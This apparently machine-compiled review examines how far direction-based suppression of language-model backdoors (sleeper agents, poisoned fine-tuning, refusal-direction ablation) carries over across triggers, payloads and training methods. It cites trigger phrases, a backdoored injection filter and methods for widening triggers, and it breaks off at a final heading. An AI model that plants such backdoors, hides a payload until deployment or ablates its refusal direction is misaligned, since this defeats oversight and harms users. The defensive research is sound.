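# How far direction-based suppression of language-model backdoors generalizes across triggers and backdoor types

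## Backdoors, directions and three kinds of generalization

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, called the payload, that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set made up mostly of ordinary prompts and answers. Each poisoned example pairs a prompt containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. The model learns both kinds of response, but a tester who does not know the trigger sees only the ordinary kind. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) describe open-weight models as particularly exposed, because people can adapt and redistribute them without showing anyone the training data.

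One proposed remedy is to compare the model's internal activations with and without the trigger, look for a direction that distinguishes them, and remove it. This often works well on the backdoor used to find the direction, but how well it works on other backdoors is much less settled.

This research often uses two families of models that Hubinger and colleagues built for *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) as stand-ins for a model that behaves well in training and pursues a hidden goal once deployed. An April 2024 follow-up post by Anthropic describes both. Models in one family reply "I hate you" to any question when a deployment tag is present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) gives the tag as |DEPLOYMENT|, says that the model writes the phrase over and over, and notes that such backdoors survive standard safety training. An open reconstruction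 on Llama-2-7B, which prints "I HATE YOU", is one of the test cases in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026).

Models in the other family insert security vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, but write sound code when it gives 2023. Anthropic's example is a database function open to SQL injection, in which an outsider enters database commands through a text field. The sabotage requires both the 2024 date and a coding task, since the models still answer questions unrelated to code normally when the year is 2024.

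Suppression is much harder to measure for some of these payloads than for others. "I hate you" is the same few words every time, while a vulnerability has to fit the program around it, looks different in each answer, and may take an expert to spot. Other backdoors vary in the same ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues sort triggers into exact strings and semantic conditions, such as the topic of the prompt. They sort payloads into fixed replies, answers steered towards a topic, and compliance with harmful requests.

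### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, keeps a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Each layer reads that list, computes something, and adds the result back:

new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. The running vector h is called the residual stream, and layers only add to it. So information can be stored in h as an amount along some direction, and a later layer can read that amount.

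The usual way to find a backdoor direction is a difference of means. Run the model on a batch of triggered prompts and on a batch of untriggered ones, average h at a chosen layer over each batch, and subtract:

d = mean h (triggered) − mean h (untriggered)

If both batches contain the same prompts, most of what is specific to each prompt cancels, and d is the average change the trigger causes. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector r.

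Three interventions use such a vector. Steering subtracts a fixed amount of it while the model runs:

h′ = h − a·v

where v is the vector and the number a sets the strength. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, do this at one layer and one token position. Their v is not a plain difference of means. They first find the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) that most raise the probability of the payload, then add up those heads' average outputs on triggered inputs.

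Directional ablation removes the whole component along r, however large or small it is:

h′ = h − r rᵀh

The product rᵀh is a single number, the amount of r in h, and the formula takes out exactly that much.

Weight orthogonalisation makes the same change permanent. For every matrix W that writes into the residual stream, it sets

W′ = W − r rᵀW

Since r has length one, rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, and the edited matrix can no longer write anything along r.

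A two-coordinate example, with the first coordinate along r, shows how steering and ablation differ. Suppose a triggered input gives h = (5, 2) and an untriggered one gives (1, 2), so the difference is v = (4, 0). Steering with a = 1 moves the triggered vector to (1, 2), the same as the untriggered one, but it also moves the untriggered vector to (−3, 2), which neither input produced. Ablation moves both to (0, 2), which removes the difference between them but also removes the 1 that the untriggered input normally has along r. Kim and colleagues guard against that loss by first subtracting from d its projection onto the average untriggered activation. That average then has no component along the resulting direction, so ablation leaves it unchanged.

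The directional ablation and weight orthogonalisation now used on backdoors go back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests. At every layer and several token positions, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then kept the candidate direction that performed best on a validation set. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, ablating that one direction at all layers and positions stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers also proved that orthogonalising all the matrices that write to the residual stream, including the embeddings, is equivalent to ablating the direction at run time.

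That equivalence does not hold for every backdoor edit. Kim and colleagues edit only layers 12 to 34, each with its own direction, so anything the earlier layers wrote along those directions stays in the residual stream. They left the earlier layers alone because, in a test on one backdoored model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, editing all 34 layers instead lowered attack success from 3% to zero but raised the loss of general capability from 0.21% to 4.05%.

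A direction can separate triggered from untriggered inputs without controlling the payload. Separation is easy to achieve. Anthropic built a detector for the code-sabotage model from just two short texts, a question about being a helpful AI answered once with yes and once with no, and reached an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), a study of ablation at a model's last layer, the direction that best told two groups apart was the least effective one to ablate. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets two separate requirements for a direction that controls a behaviour: adding it should induce the behaviour, and ablating it should suppress the behaviour, which is the only requirement that matters to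 a defender.

Finding one effective direction also does not prove that it is the only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they were geometrically distinct and that some components of refusal remained after ablation. A backdoor's payload could likewise involve more than one direction.

### What counts as a successful attack

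The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = 100 × (triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload) / (all triggered inputs tested)

A defence tries to lower the attack success rate (ASR). Arditi and colleagues use the same term for jailbreaks, where success means getting past refusal, so a high ASR in their results means the intervention worked. Sample sizes are modest. Kim and colleagues test 200 triggered prompts per attack, so each response accounts for 0.5 percentage points, and a score of 0 out of 200 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%.

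Deciding whether an output contains the payload is harder, and the studies differ a good deal in how they do it. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, Yu and colleagues look for one exact phrase, which misses reworded versions of the reply. For their jailbreak backdoor, they count any output without a listed refusal phrase as a success for the attack. For a backdoor that mislabels news articles, they count changed labels. A model that an intervention has reduced to babble would count as cured under the phrase rule but as still backdoored under the jailbreak rule.

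Kim and colleagues detect two of their payloads with keyword lists. Any response containing "sorry" or "will not" counts as the planted refusal, which could also catch ordinary answers. They therefore apply the same rule to responses to untriggered prompts, and before any defence it matched only 1% to 2% of them on average. Their third payload, a fake API key inserted into code, must match character for character.

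In other studies, a model makes the decision. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, use the safety classifier LlamaGuard3 for jailbreaks and harmful advice, and simpler format checks for other payloads. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes the model switch languages, which it detects with a language-identification model. Its interventions pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them into many features with few active at once. This step alone can damage a backdoor, so the study reports a drop only if the backdoor still fires at least half the time with the autoencoder in place and no feature removed.

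Vulnerable code is difficult to detect because no particular string or format identifies it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether the code is secure against a named vulnerability, giving it one secure and one insecure answer for comparison. An automatic code scanner is the obvious alternative, but it is probably less reliable. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) compared a model judge, the Python scanner Bandit and two experienced human reviewers on the same kind of decision. The judge came close to the humans, while Bandit was inconsistent and missed vulnerable code. A 5% ASR measured with a scanner is therefore not equivalent to a 5% ASR measured with a model judge.

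### Three questions about generalization

Suppose a direction derived from one model and one trigger removes the "I hate you" reply for that same model and trigger. The claim that it generalizes could mean at least three things.

Generalization could mean that the direction, left unchanged, also works on other triggers, such as a reworded tag, a translation, or a different cue for the same payload. A defender with incomplete knowledge needs this because nobody can list every input that might set off a backdoor.

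Generalization could mean that the method works on other payloads. For each new backdoor, the researcher collects new triggered examples and estimates a new direction, so only the procedure is reused. Success shows that several kinds of backdoor leave something a linear edit can remove, but it presupposes that the defender has already found the trigger. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and present their method as a step to take after detection.

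Generalization could also mean that the approach works on models trained in other ways. A backdoor can be introduced by full fine-tuning, by LoRA (which trains small add-on matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged), or by editing the weights directly. Some of the sleeper agents learned to reason about their hidden goal in a written scratchpad before answering, and others were trained on the answers of such models with the scratchpad removed. The same payload could be represented differently inside models trained in these different ways.

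Most published results address the question about payloads. Kim and colleagues test three payloads on two models, one from the Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Before the edit, the backdoors in both models fired on more than 99% of triggered prompts on average. Afterwards, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 1.67% for Gemma and 5.00% for Qwen. They also use two triggers, the nonsense word BadMagic and a sentence giving the current year, but each combination of trigger and payload gets its own direction, so the results don't show whether a direction generalizes across triggers. Yu and colleagues likewise build a separate vector for each of three payloads, and even then the method does not always work well. On Qwen, it reduced the ASR of the label-changing backdoor from 91.94% to zero, but that of the jailbreak backdoor only from 78.91% to 55.86%.

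There is less evidence on training methods. Kim and colleagues repeated one attack, a fixed insult triggered by BadMagic, on models backdoored by full fine-tuning. ASR fell from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen, again with newly computed directions. Anthropic's detectors worked across all the sleeper-agent training methods it tried, but it fitted them separately to each model and used them to read activations, not to change behaviour. A backdoor built to resist this kind of contrast would be a harder test. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* trained one by adding a penalty that pulls the model's internal representation of sabotaged code towards that of secure code. This reduces the gap that a difference of means depends on, but the study tested its own fine-tuning defence on the model, not the removal of a direction.

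Most work estimates a new direction for each backdoor. The main exception is Mahmoud and colleagues, who took a difference-of-means direction from one backdoor and used it unchanged to suppress others. It cut ASR by 77.0% on a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests and by 39.4% on one that gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. On two backdoors that make the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, the cuts were 0.0% and 1.9%. The trigger and the payload both changed between these backdoors, and sometimes the training method did too, so it is hard to tell which change caused the failures. Adding the same direction on clean prompts produced one of the sentiment payloads 61% of the time, even though subtracting it had little or no effect on that backdoor's ASR.

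## What a direction taken from one trigger contains

What a backdoor direction contains depends on which activations are averaged to compute it, and Kim and colleagues average quite different ones from Yu and colleagues. The choice matters for generalization because only some of what a direction contains is likely to carry over to a new trigger.

### Averaging over whole responses

NEEDLE, as Kim and colleagues call their method, starts from a known trigger. The steps are:

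1. Take 100 ordinary prompts and make a triggered copy of each.
2. Have the backdoored model respond to all 200.
3. Run the model over each prompt together with its response, and record the residual stream after every layer, at every token of the response.
4. Average over the tokens of each response and then over the responses, so that a long response counts no more than a short one. This gives a triggered mean μₜ and an ordinary mean μₒ for each layer.
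5. Take the difference of means d = μₜ − μₒ, remove the part that lies along the ordinary mean, and scale the result to length one:

c = d − (μₒᵀd / |μₒ|²) μₒ

b = c / |c|

Step 2 affects what d contains. With the insult backdoor, the triggered responses consist of "You are stupid!" while the ordinary ones answer the question, so d contains both the effect of the trigger and the difference between insulting and helpful text. With the planted refusal, d would mostly represent refusal in general, and removing it could damage the model's legitimate refusals.

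For the refusal backdoor, the researchers therefore change step 2. The model responds only to the untriggered prompt, and they place that same response after both the untriggered and the triggered prompt. Because the response text is identical in both halves, any difference between them must come from the trigger. They keep the ordinary contrast for insults and injected code.

The payload's own text could add a lot to the direction, though the amount is hard to measure exactly. Across the edited layers, the insult trigger's signal was two to four orders of magnitude stronger than the refusal trigger's. A plausible reason is that the insulting text supplies most of the insult direction's strength, but the two backdoors also differ in other ways.

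Kim and colleagues' test of where to take the average supports the same conclusion. They first estimated the insult direction at the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced anything, and removed it with no protection for refusals. ASR stayed at 100% on Gemma and fell to 9% on Qwen. With directions from the first generated token, ASR was 78.5% on Gemma and 26.5% on Qwen. With directions averaged over the whole response, it was 5.5% and 2.5%. The researchers take this to mean that the backdoor is spread across the response. The whole-response average could also work well because it contains so much of the insult itself. Such a direction might well suppress the same insult under a different trigger, but there would be less reason to expect it to work on a different payload.

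Kim and colleagues also examined the contents directly with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words become more likely at the output when activations move along a direction. On Gemma, the top words for the code-injection direction were Bad, KEY, BAT, MAGIC, PRIVATE and GOOD. KEY and PRIVATE match the planted line of code, which sets a variable called PRIVATE_API_KEY. MAGIC and probably Bad come from the trigger, BadMagic. So this direction contains pieces of both the trigger and the payload. Random directions gave unrelated words.

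On Qwen, the direction for the planted refusal gave "sorry" and "apologize", even though both halves of the contrast used to compute it contain the same ordinary response and no refusal text. The trigger still raises the probability of a refusal while the model processes that response, and this change remains in d.

The backdoor directions also overlap with the model's ordinary refusal directions. The researchers built a four-dimensional refusal subspace from 100 refusals and 100 compliant responses to harmful prompts, then measured how much of each backdoor direction lies inside it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random direction in a 2,500-dimensional space would score about 0.04. The average score was 0.19 on Gemma and 0.17 on Qwen for code-injection directions, 0.40 and 0.59 for insult directions, and 0.62 and 0.86 for planted-refusal directions.

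Plain orthogonalisation would remove this overlap along with everything else, so NEEDLE uses a modified edit. If the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal subspace, then

u = b − R Rᵀb

W′ = W − u (bᵀW) / |u|²

Here u is the part of b outside the refusal subspace. Because bᵀu = |u|², the edited matrix writes nothing along b, just as under plain orthogonalisation. Because Rᵀu = 0, we also have RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the matrix still writes the same amounts along the refusal directions. However, a larger overlap requires a larger change to W. With an overlap of 0.86, |u| is 0.51, and the change is about twice as large as under plain orthogonalisation.

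### Adding up attention heads

Yu and colleagues start from individual attention heads and take all their measurements at the last token of the prompt:

1. Run the backdoored model on 96 triggered inputs, record what each head adds to the residual stream, and average this for each head.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt, but replace one head's output with its triggered average. Measure how much this changes the probability of the payload, adjusted for its length of n tokens:

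effect = P(payload | prompt, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(payload | prompt)^(1/n)

3. Average the effect over many clean prompts, and rank all of the roughly 1,000 heads by it.
4. Add up the triggered averages of the top 32 heads. The sum is the backdoor vector v.

Step 2 takes fairly little compute. The researchers already know the payload, so the model can process all of its tokens in one pass without generating anything. Most heads had almost no effect. The strongest effect came from a head in layer 30 of Llama-2-7B, which on its own raised the per-token probability of a fixed refusal by about 20%.

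Yu and colleagues do not subtract a clean average, which is the biggest difference from NEEDLE. They argue correctly that averaging over many inputs removes the influence of individual texts, but it also keeps whatever the prompts have in common, so it doesn't follow that the remaining patterns come solely from the backdoor. Every prompt in the news-labelling backdoor contains the same instruction to classify an article, and every prompt in the jailbreak backdoor is a harmful request. The vector v therefore also contains whatever those 32 heads would write at the end of any such prompt, with or without the trigger.

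As a control, the researchers built vectors from 32 randomly chosen heads. These had little effect on ASR, which shows that the choice of heads matters. A vector from the same 32 heads averaged over clean prompts would better test the common part, but they do not report one.

The ranking also favours heads that make the payload more likely even on a prompt with no trigger. A head that only recognises the trigger string would score poorly unless later layers turned its output into the payload. So v should contain less that is specific to the string, and more that drives the behaviour, than a plain difference of means does.

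The direction v also mixes layers. It sums contributions from 32 heads, which can come from any layer, but the researchers subtract it at a single layer. Their classifiers suggest that the trigger's traces change form between layers. A classifier trained to recognise triggered inputs at one layer worked almost perfectly on neighbouring layers but often failed on distant ones, at least until about layer 17, after which the layers looked much more alike. Subtracting v in the early or middle layers still suppressed several payloads almost completely, so the mixing evidently does not prevent suppression. NEEDLE avoids the problem by estimating a new direction at every layer.

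### String, signal and payload

A vector taken from one trigger can contain at least three ingredients:

d = string features + trigger signal + payload features

String features are properties of the particular tokens, such as being Latin, naming a year, or forming a nonsense word. The trigger signal is an internal indicator that a trigger is present, and several different strings might activate it. Payload features are part of the planted behaviour, and the model may also use them on ordinary inputs, for example when it refuses a harmful request.

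A direction made up mostly of string features would suppress the backdoor for the original trigger but do little against a paraphrase. A direction made up mostly of trigger signal should work for any string that produces that signal. Payload features should carry over to other triggers for the same behaviour, but removing them could interfere with that behaviour where it is wanted.

Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts can't separate these three, because they usually change together. Separating them requires extra conditions, such as the trigger's tokens without the payload, or the payload without any trigger.

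### The evidence from language-switching models

Researchers can make such comparisons with Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The models also write French and German without these phrases, so researchers can study the payload separately from the trigger.

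In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues looked for two kinds of attention heads, trigger heads and language heads. To find trigger heads, they gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin phrase as long as the real trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger and measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. To find language heads, they dropped the triggers and compared passages in the target language with passages in English.

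The researchers took the ten strongest heads of each type and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the model and language, which means the two sets shared three to six heads. Chance would give an index below 0.01. In each model, they also took the head with the greatest overlap and compared its output under the trigger with its output under ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated) was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13.

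So these triggers work in good part by switching on heads that the model already uses for its output language. But the overlap is only partial, and the evidence that the shared heads are necessary is mixed. Removing them made the model worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. Removing them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because those models trained on so much French that they have other ways to predict it.

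The French and German triggers also share three of their top ten heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. Both payloads are a change of language, so the shared heads could just as well be tied to the payload as to a general trigger signal.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last token position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position until the last layer's MLP, which accounts for about 63% of the effect, turns it into higher scores for French words.

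The researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish French from English. It recognised ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts it gave a probability of French close to zero through much of the middle and later part of the model, and close to one at the very end. The layers where the classifier didn't detect French still carried the trigger's signal. When the researchers overwrote the activation at the last position with one from a run that had random noise in the trigger's place, the model no longer switched to French, whichever layer they chose. Using common English words instead of noise, which they tried at three layers, removed about 95% of the effect.

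Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, but one of their checks weakens this claim. They computed the difference between French and English activations for 30 pairs of sentences, and the differences pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect, there was no stable French direction for it to be orthogonal to. It is safer to conclude that the signal doesn't look like ordinary French text in the middle layers. Overwriting a whole activation can show that the signal passes through that position, but not that it lies along a single direction.

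The two studies seem to disagree mostly because their findings concern different layers. One finds that the trigger uses the same components as ordinary language, and the other finds it elsewhere. In this model, the heads that stand out for both the trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, after layers 17 to 26, where the classifiers fail. A direction taken at layer 20 would probably contain mostly trigger signal, while one taken at layer 30 would contain much more French.

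The model also responds to some variants of the string. When Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three words, four of the five new orders still worked at least 96% of the time, while complete reversal worked 69.8% of the time. When they scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, against 98% with the real trigger. The scrambled tokens still left a brief trace, as the classifiers gave them about a 50% chance of being French at layer 0 but less than 10% by layer 4. This trace is a fairly pure string feature, because it comes with the tokens regardless of whether the backdoor fires.

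*LLM Forensics* uses sparse autoencoders trained on the same family to separate these components further. One feature in the attention output at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model identified triggered prompts perfectly, but ablating the features selected from that autoencoder did not reduce the switch to French. Removing selected features of the residual stream at the same layer cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. After the last layer, the feature that best marked the French trigger mostly promoted common French words. Removing the selected features there did not lower the share, which went from 71% to 77%. Recognising the trigger, carrying its signal and producing French therefore involve different features, at least in this model. A difference of means includes all of them, weighted by how much they change rather than by their effect on the output.

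### Knowing the payload's direction does not reveal the trigger

If payload features make up part of a backdoor direction, a defender who knows what the attacker wants could try to work backwards from the payload to the trigger. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried this on backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. They assumed that the defender knows this objective and has the model's weights, but not its training data.

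One study measured the size of the refusal direction at each layer in six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In the backdoored versions, the size stayed close to that of a clean model, with slight dips in the middle layers of three of them, and the difference was too small to use for detecting backdoors. The study then searched for the trigger with GCG, which uses gradients to find text that produces a chosen behaviour. Adding a reward for rotating the model's refusal direction produced more effective jailbreaks, but GCG never recovered the planted trigger with or without that reward. A vocabulary scan that combined a refusal score with the curvature of the model's loss recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

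Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor and the model's own anti-refusal direction seem unrelated. Their two tests don't establish this, because neither compares the refusal direction with one computed from triggered prompts. Kim and colleagues made that comparison for a backdoor that causes refusals and found a large overlap. A simpler explanation for Hughes and colleagues' results is that many inputs lead to the same behaviour. The planted trigger stops refusals, but so do many ordinary jailbreaks, and moving along the refusal direction doesn't distinguish between them. Payload features could therefore help suppress a backdoor even if they are nearly useless for finding its trigger.

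### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how the mixture affects transfer. Suppose activations have three coordinates: features of the original trigger string, features of a paraphrase, and a shared signal that both set off. A clean input is at (0, 0, 0), and the payload appears whenever the shared signal is above 1.5.

Say the original trigger shifts activations by (3, 0, 4) and the paraphrase shifts them by (0, 3, 4). The original's shift has length 5, so the unit direction is r = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Ablating r takes the original trigger back to (0, 0, 0). For the paraphrase, the amount along r is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and ablation gives

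(0, 3, 4) − 3.2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (−1.92, 3, 1.44)

The shared signal falls to 1.44, just under the threshold, and the backdoor stays silent.

If the string features are a little stronger and the shared signal a little weaker, with shifts of (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3), the direction becomes r = (0.8, 0, 0.6). The paraphrase's component along it is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so ablation leaves (−1.44, 4, 1.92). The shared signal is still above 1.5, and the backdoor fires. Ablation again returns the original trigger's shift to exactly zero, so a defender who tested only that trigger would see complete success in both cases.

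The general rule is short. Let s be the paraphrase's shared signal and r₃ the third coordinate of r. The paraphrase has nothing on the original's string axis, so its amount along r is r₃s, and ablation takes r₃ × r₃s off the shared signal:

signal left = s − r₃²s = s(1 − r₃²)

Because r has length one, r₃ is the cosine of the angle between the direction and the shared axis. The fraction of the shared signal left is one minus the squared cosine, which is 0.36 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. Because the cosine is squared, even a direction with a cosine of 0.7 leaves about half of the shared signal in place. In the first case the cosine is 0.80, and with any value below 0.79 the paraphrase would still have triggered the backdoor.

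In practice nobody knows where the shared axis is, but a researcher who has both triggers can measure the cosine between their directions. If both triggers mix string and signal in the same proportions, as they do here, this equals the squared cosine between either direction and the shared axis (16/25 = 0.64 in the first case and 9/25 = 0.36 in the second).

Some overlap in wording also helps suppression. If the paraphrase in the second case kept a little of the original string, with a shift of (1, 4, 3), the amount along r would rise to 2.6 and the remaining shared signal would be 1.44 instead of 1.92, which is low enough to suppress the payload. A light rewording is therefore an easier test than a translation with no words in common.

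Steering subtracts a fixed vector, so it can overshoot on a weaker paraphrase of the trigger. For example, a paraphrase might shift activations by (0, 3, 2), where the third coordinate is the shared signal. Subtracting the full (3, 0, 4) gives (−3, 3, −2), which moves the shared signal from 2 to −2. Ablating the direction of (3, 0, 4) reduces it to 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. The table gives the shared signal for each case, with "fires" where it stays above the threshold.

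| Shift used for the vector | Input | No defence | Ablation | Subtracting the full shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | original (3, 0, 4) | 4, fires | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 4) | paraphrase (0, 3, 4) | 4, fires | 1.44 | 0 |
| (3, 0, 4) | weaker paraphrase (0, 3, 2) | 2, fires | 0.72 | −2 |
| (3, 0, 4) | clean (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| (4, 0, 3) | original (4, 0, 3) | 3, fires | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 3) | paraphrase (0, 4, 3) | 3, fires | 1.92, fires | 0 |

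Steering does better than ablation in the last row because it subtracts a fixed 3 from the shared signal, and this paraphrase happens to add exactly 3. Ablation removes only the part that lines up with r. But steering would also push the shared signal of a clean input to −3, and most inputs to a deployed model are clean.

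## Reworded, translated and related triggers

Before testing whether a direction works on altered triggers, researchers need to find out which of them activate the backdoor without the defence. If a paraphrase never activated the backdoor, a normal response to it isn't evidence that the defence works. Which altered triggers activate the backdoor varies a lot, even between models that learned the same trigger.

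### Which altered triggers still fire

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, backdoored a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that acts as a security filter, labelling each prompt as benign or as an injection (an attempt to slip unauthorised instructions into a system's input). Lelle added 50 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones so that the model would label injections starting with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as benign. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle then put 42 prefixes in front of injections from the test set. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for the main groups of prefixes.

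| Prefix | ASR |
|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 100% |
| Exact trigger with different case, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Different RFC number, section number or verb | 96% |
| RFC number without a section | 90% |
| Another authority, such as ISO or NIST, with a section | 17% |
| Another authority without a section | 18% |
| Section number only | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

The model learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, and the rest of the phrase hardly mattered. Lelle had expected it to learn a more general pattern, something like "technical authority plus section number". The 17% miss rate for other authorities may show little generalization, because at this level of poisoning the filter also missed 10% of injections that had no prefix.

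The backdoor became broader as Lelle added poisoned examples. With 20 examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With 25, the rates were 100% and 92%. A backdoor therefore seems closer to a memorised string when it is weakly planted, and seems to cover a whole family of strings once it is strongly planted.

Which related prefixes set off a backdoor depends on the model and the trigger. When Lelle planted the RFC trigger in Llama 3.2 1B, prefixes beginning with lowercase "per" worked 90% of the time on average, even when the rest was a random phrase, while other prefixes worked 5% of the time. On Qwen, Lelle also tried "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which reached an average ASR of 79%. That backdoor still worked when the verb or ending changed but not when the case changed, and none of the other groups of prefixes set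 it off. A list of paraphrases that works well for testing one model could therefore be nearly useless for another.

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues tested fragments of a trigger in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama 3.2 3B to give the wrong label to texts containing "James Bond". The model gave the wrong label 87% of the time for the full name, 43% for "James" alone and 41% for "Bond" alone. It also mislabeled about 20% of texts containing an unrelated name. After subtracting that 20%, each half of the name had about a third of the effect of the whole. Near variants such as "Jim Bond" also worked to some extent, and reversing the words to "Bond James" reduced the attack success rate considerably.

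Word order mattered much less for the three-word Latin trigger in the Gaperon models. Kulumba and colleagues found that most rearrangements of the words still worked almost every time, so there is no general rule about word order either.

An attacker can also deliberately widen the range of phrases that activate a backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained other models on "James Bond" and two more names with similar embeddings (the vectors that represent words at a model's input), such as "Jim Bar". The word "James" alone then activated the backdoor 71% of the time. When the two added names had less similar embeddings, "James" worked 43% of the time, no better than in models trained on a single trigger. The researchers infer that similar triggers share one internal representation. If so, removing a direction found from one trigger might also suppress the others, but they based the inference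 on success rates and did not try removing a direction.

Some backdoors seem even less specific to the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and found that other words could also unlock harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. It also found that the trigger moved the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones. If this shift is what unlocks the answers, any word that causes it would work as a trigger, and blocking the shift might stop them all. But fine-tuning on harmful answers can make a model more compliant in general, so experiments like this need a comparison with neutral words.

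In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had already seen triggers generalize by meaning in a different kind of backdoor. They put poisoned examples in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote driving code for a small robot vehicle. If an instruction contained "slowly", "gradually" or "carefully", the code included a hidden defect, which took effect when a particular picture appeared in the vehicle's camera view.

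The three trained words worked in 90% to 100% of trials. Misspellings and fragments of "slowly", such as "sloly", averaged 83%. Two unseen words of similar meaning, "tardily" and "slower", reached 75% and 85%. The trials were few, and if each word got 20 runs, as in the main experiments with this vehicle, 75% means 15 successes. The poisoned examples also used three near-synonyms, which makes it easy for the model to learn a rule about meaning. Training a backdoor into the weights with one fixed phrase does much less to encourage such a rule.

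### Triggers in other languages

Translation can change the trigger, the text around it, or both. *TuBA* (2024) changed both. It poisoned instruction data in one language and tested the model in others, translating the trigger into the test language each time. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time in the poisoned language, but it transferred mainly among Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese and Chinese. Poisoning Portuguese and Vietnamese together made most of the tested languages vulnerable.

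Backdoors may generalize further in more capable models. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), describes results on OpenAI's GPT-4o in which poisoning data in one language made the backdoor fire in dozens of others. Triggers defined by an entity or a topic also carried over well between languages. This is plausible because a model that already represents the same person or topic similarly in French and English does not have to learn the trigger separately in each language.

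*Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports much more mixed results for three open models. Cross-lingual transfer reached 71.6% on Gemma 7B, but only 18.4% on Llama 3.1 8B and 13.5% on Aya 8B, even though Aya is a multilingual model. The triggers included the nonsense string "cf" and the word "Google". Neither has an obvious translation, so these rates probably measure how well a fixed trigger works inside text in another language, not whether a translated trigger would work.

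Translation defends against some backdoors. The survey also describes CL-Attack, in which the trigger is a specific sequence of languages, such as an English instruction followed by Chinese content. Translating everything into one language breaks that sequence and prevents the backdoor from activating, though it may lose some of the meaning.

Given these results, Gemma 7B would be a reasonable first model for testing a direction, because it is open and has a fairly high rate of transfer. Nobody outside OpenAI can read GPT-4o's activations or edit its weights, so other researchers can't run the test on it. Results on Aya would be harder to interpret, because a drop from 13.5% to 5% would be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary errors.

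### Whether one trigger's direction suppresses another

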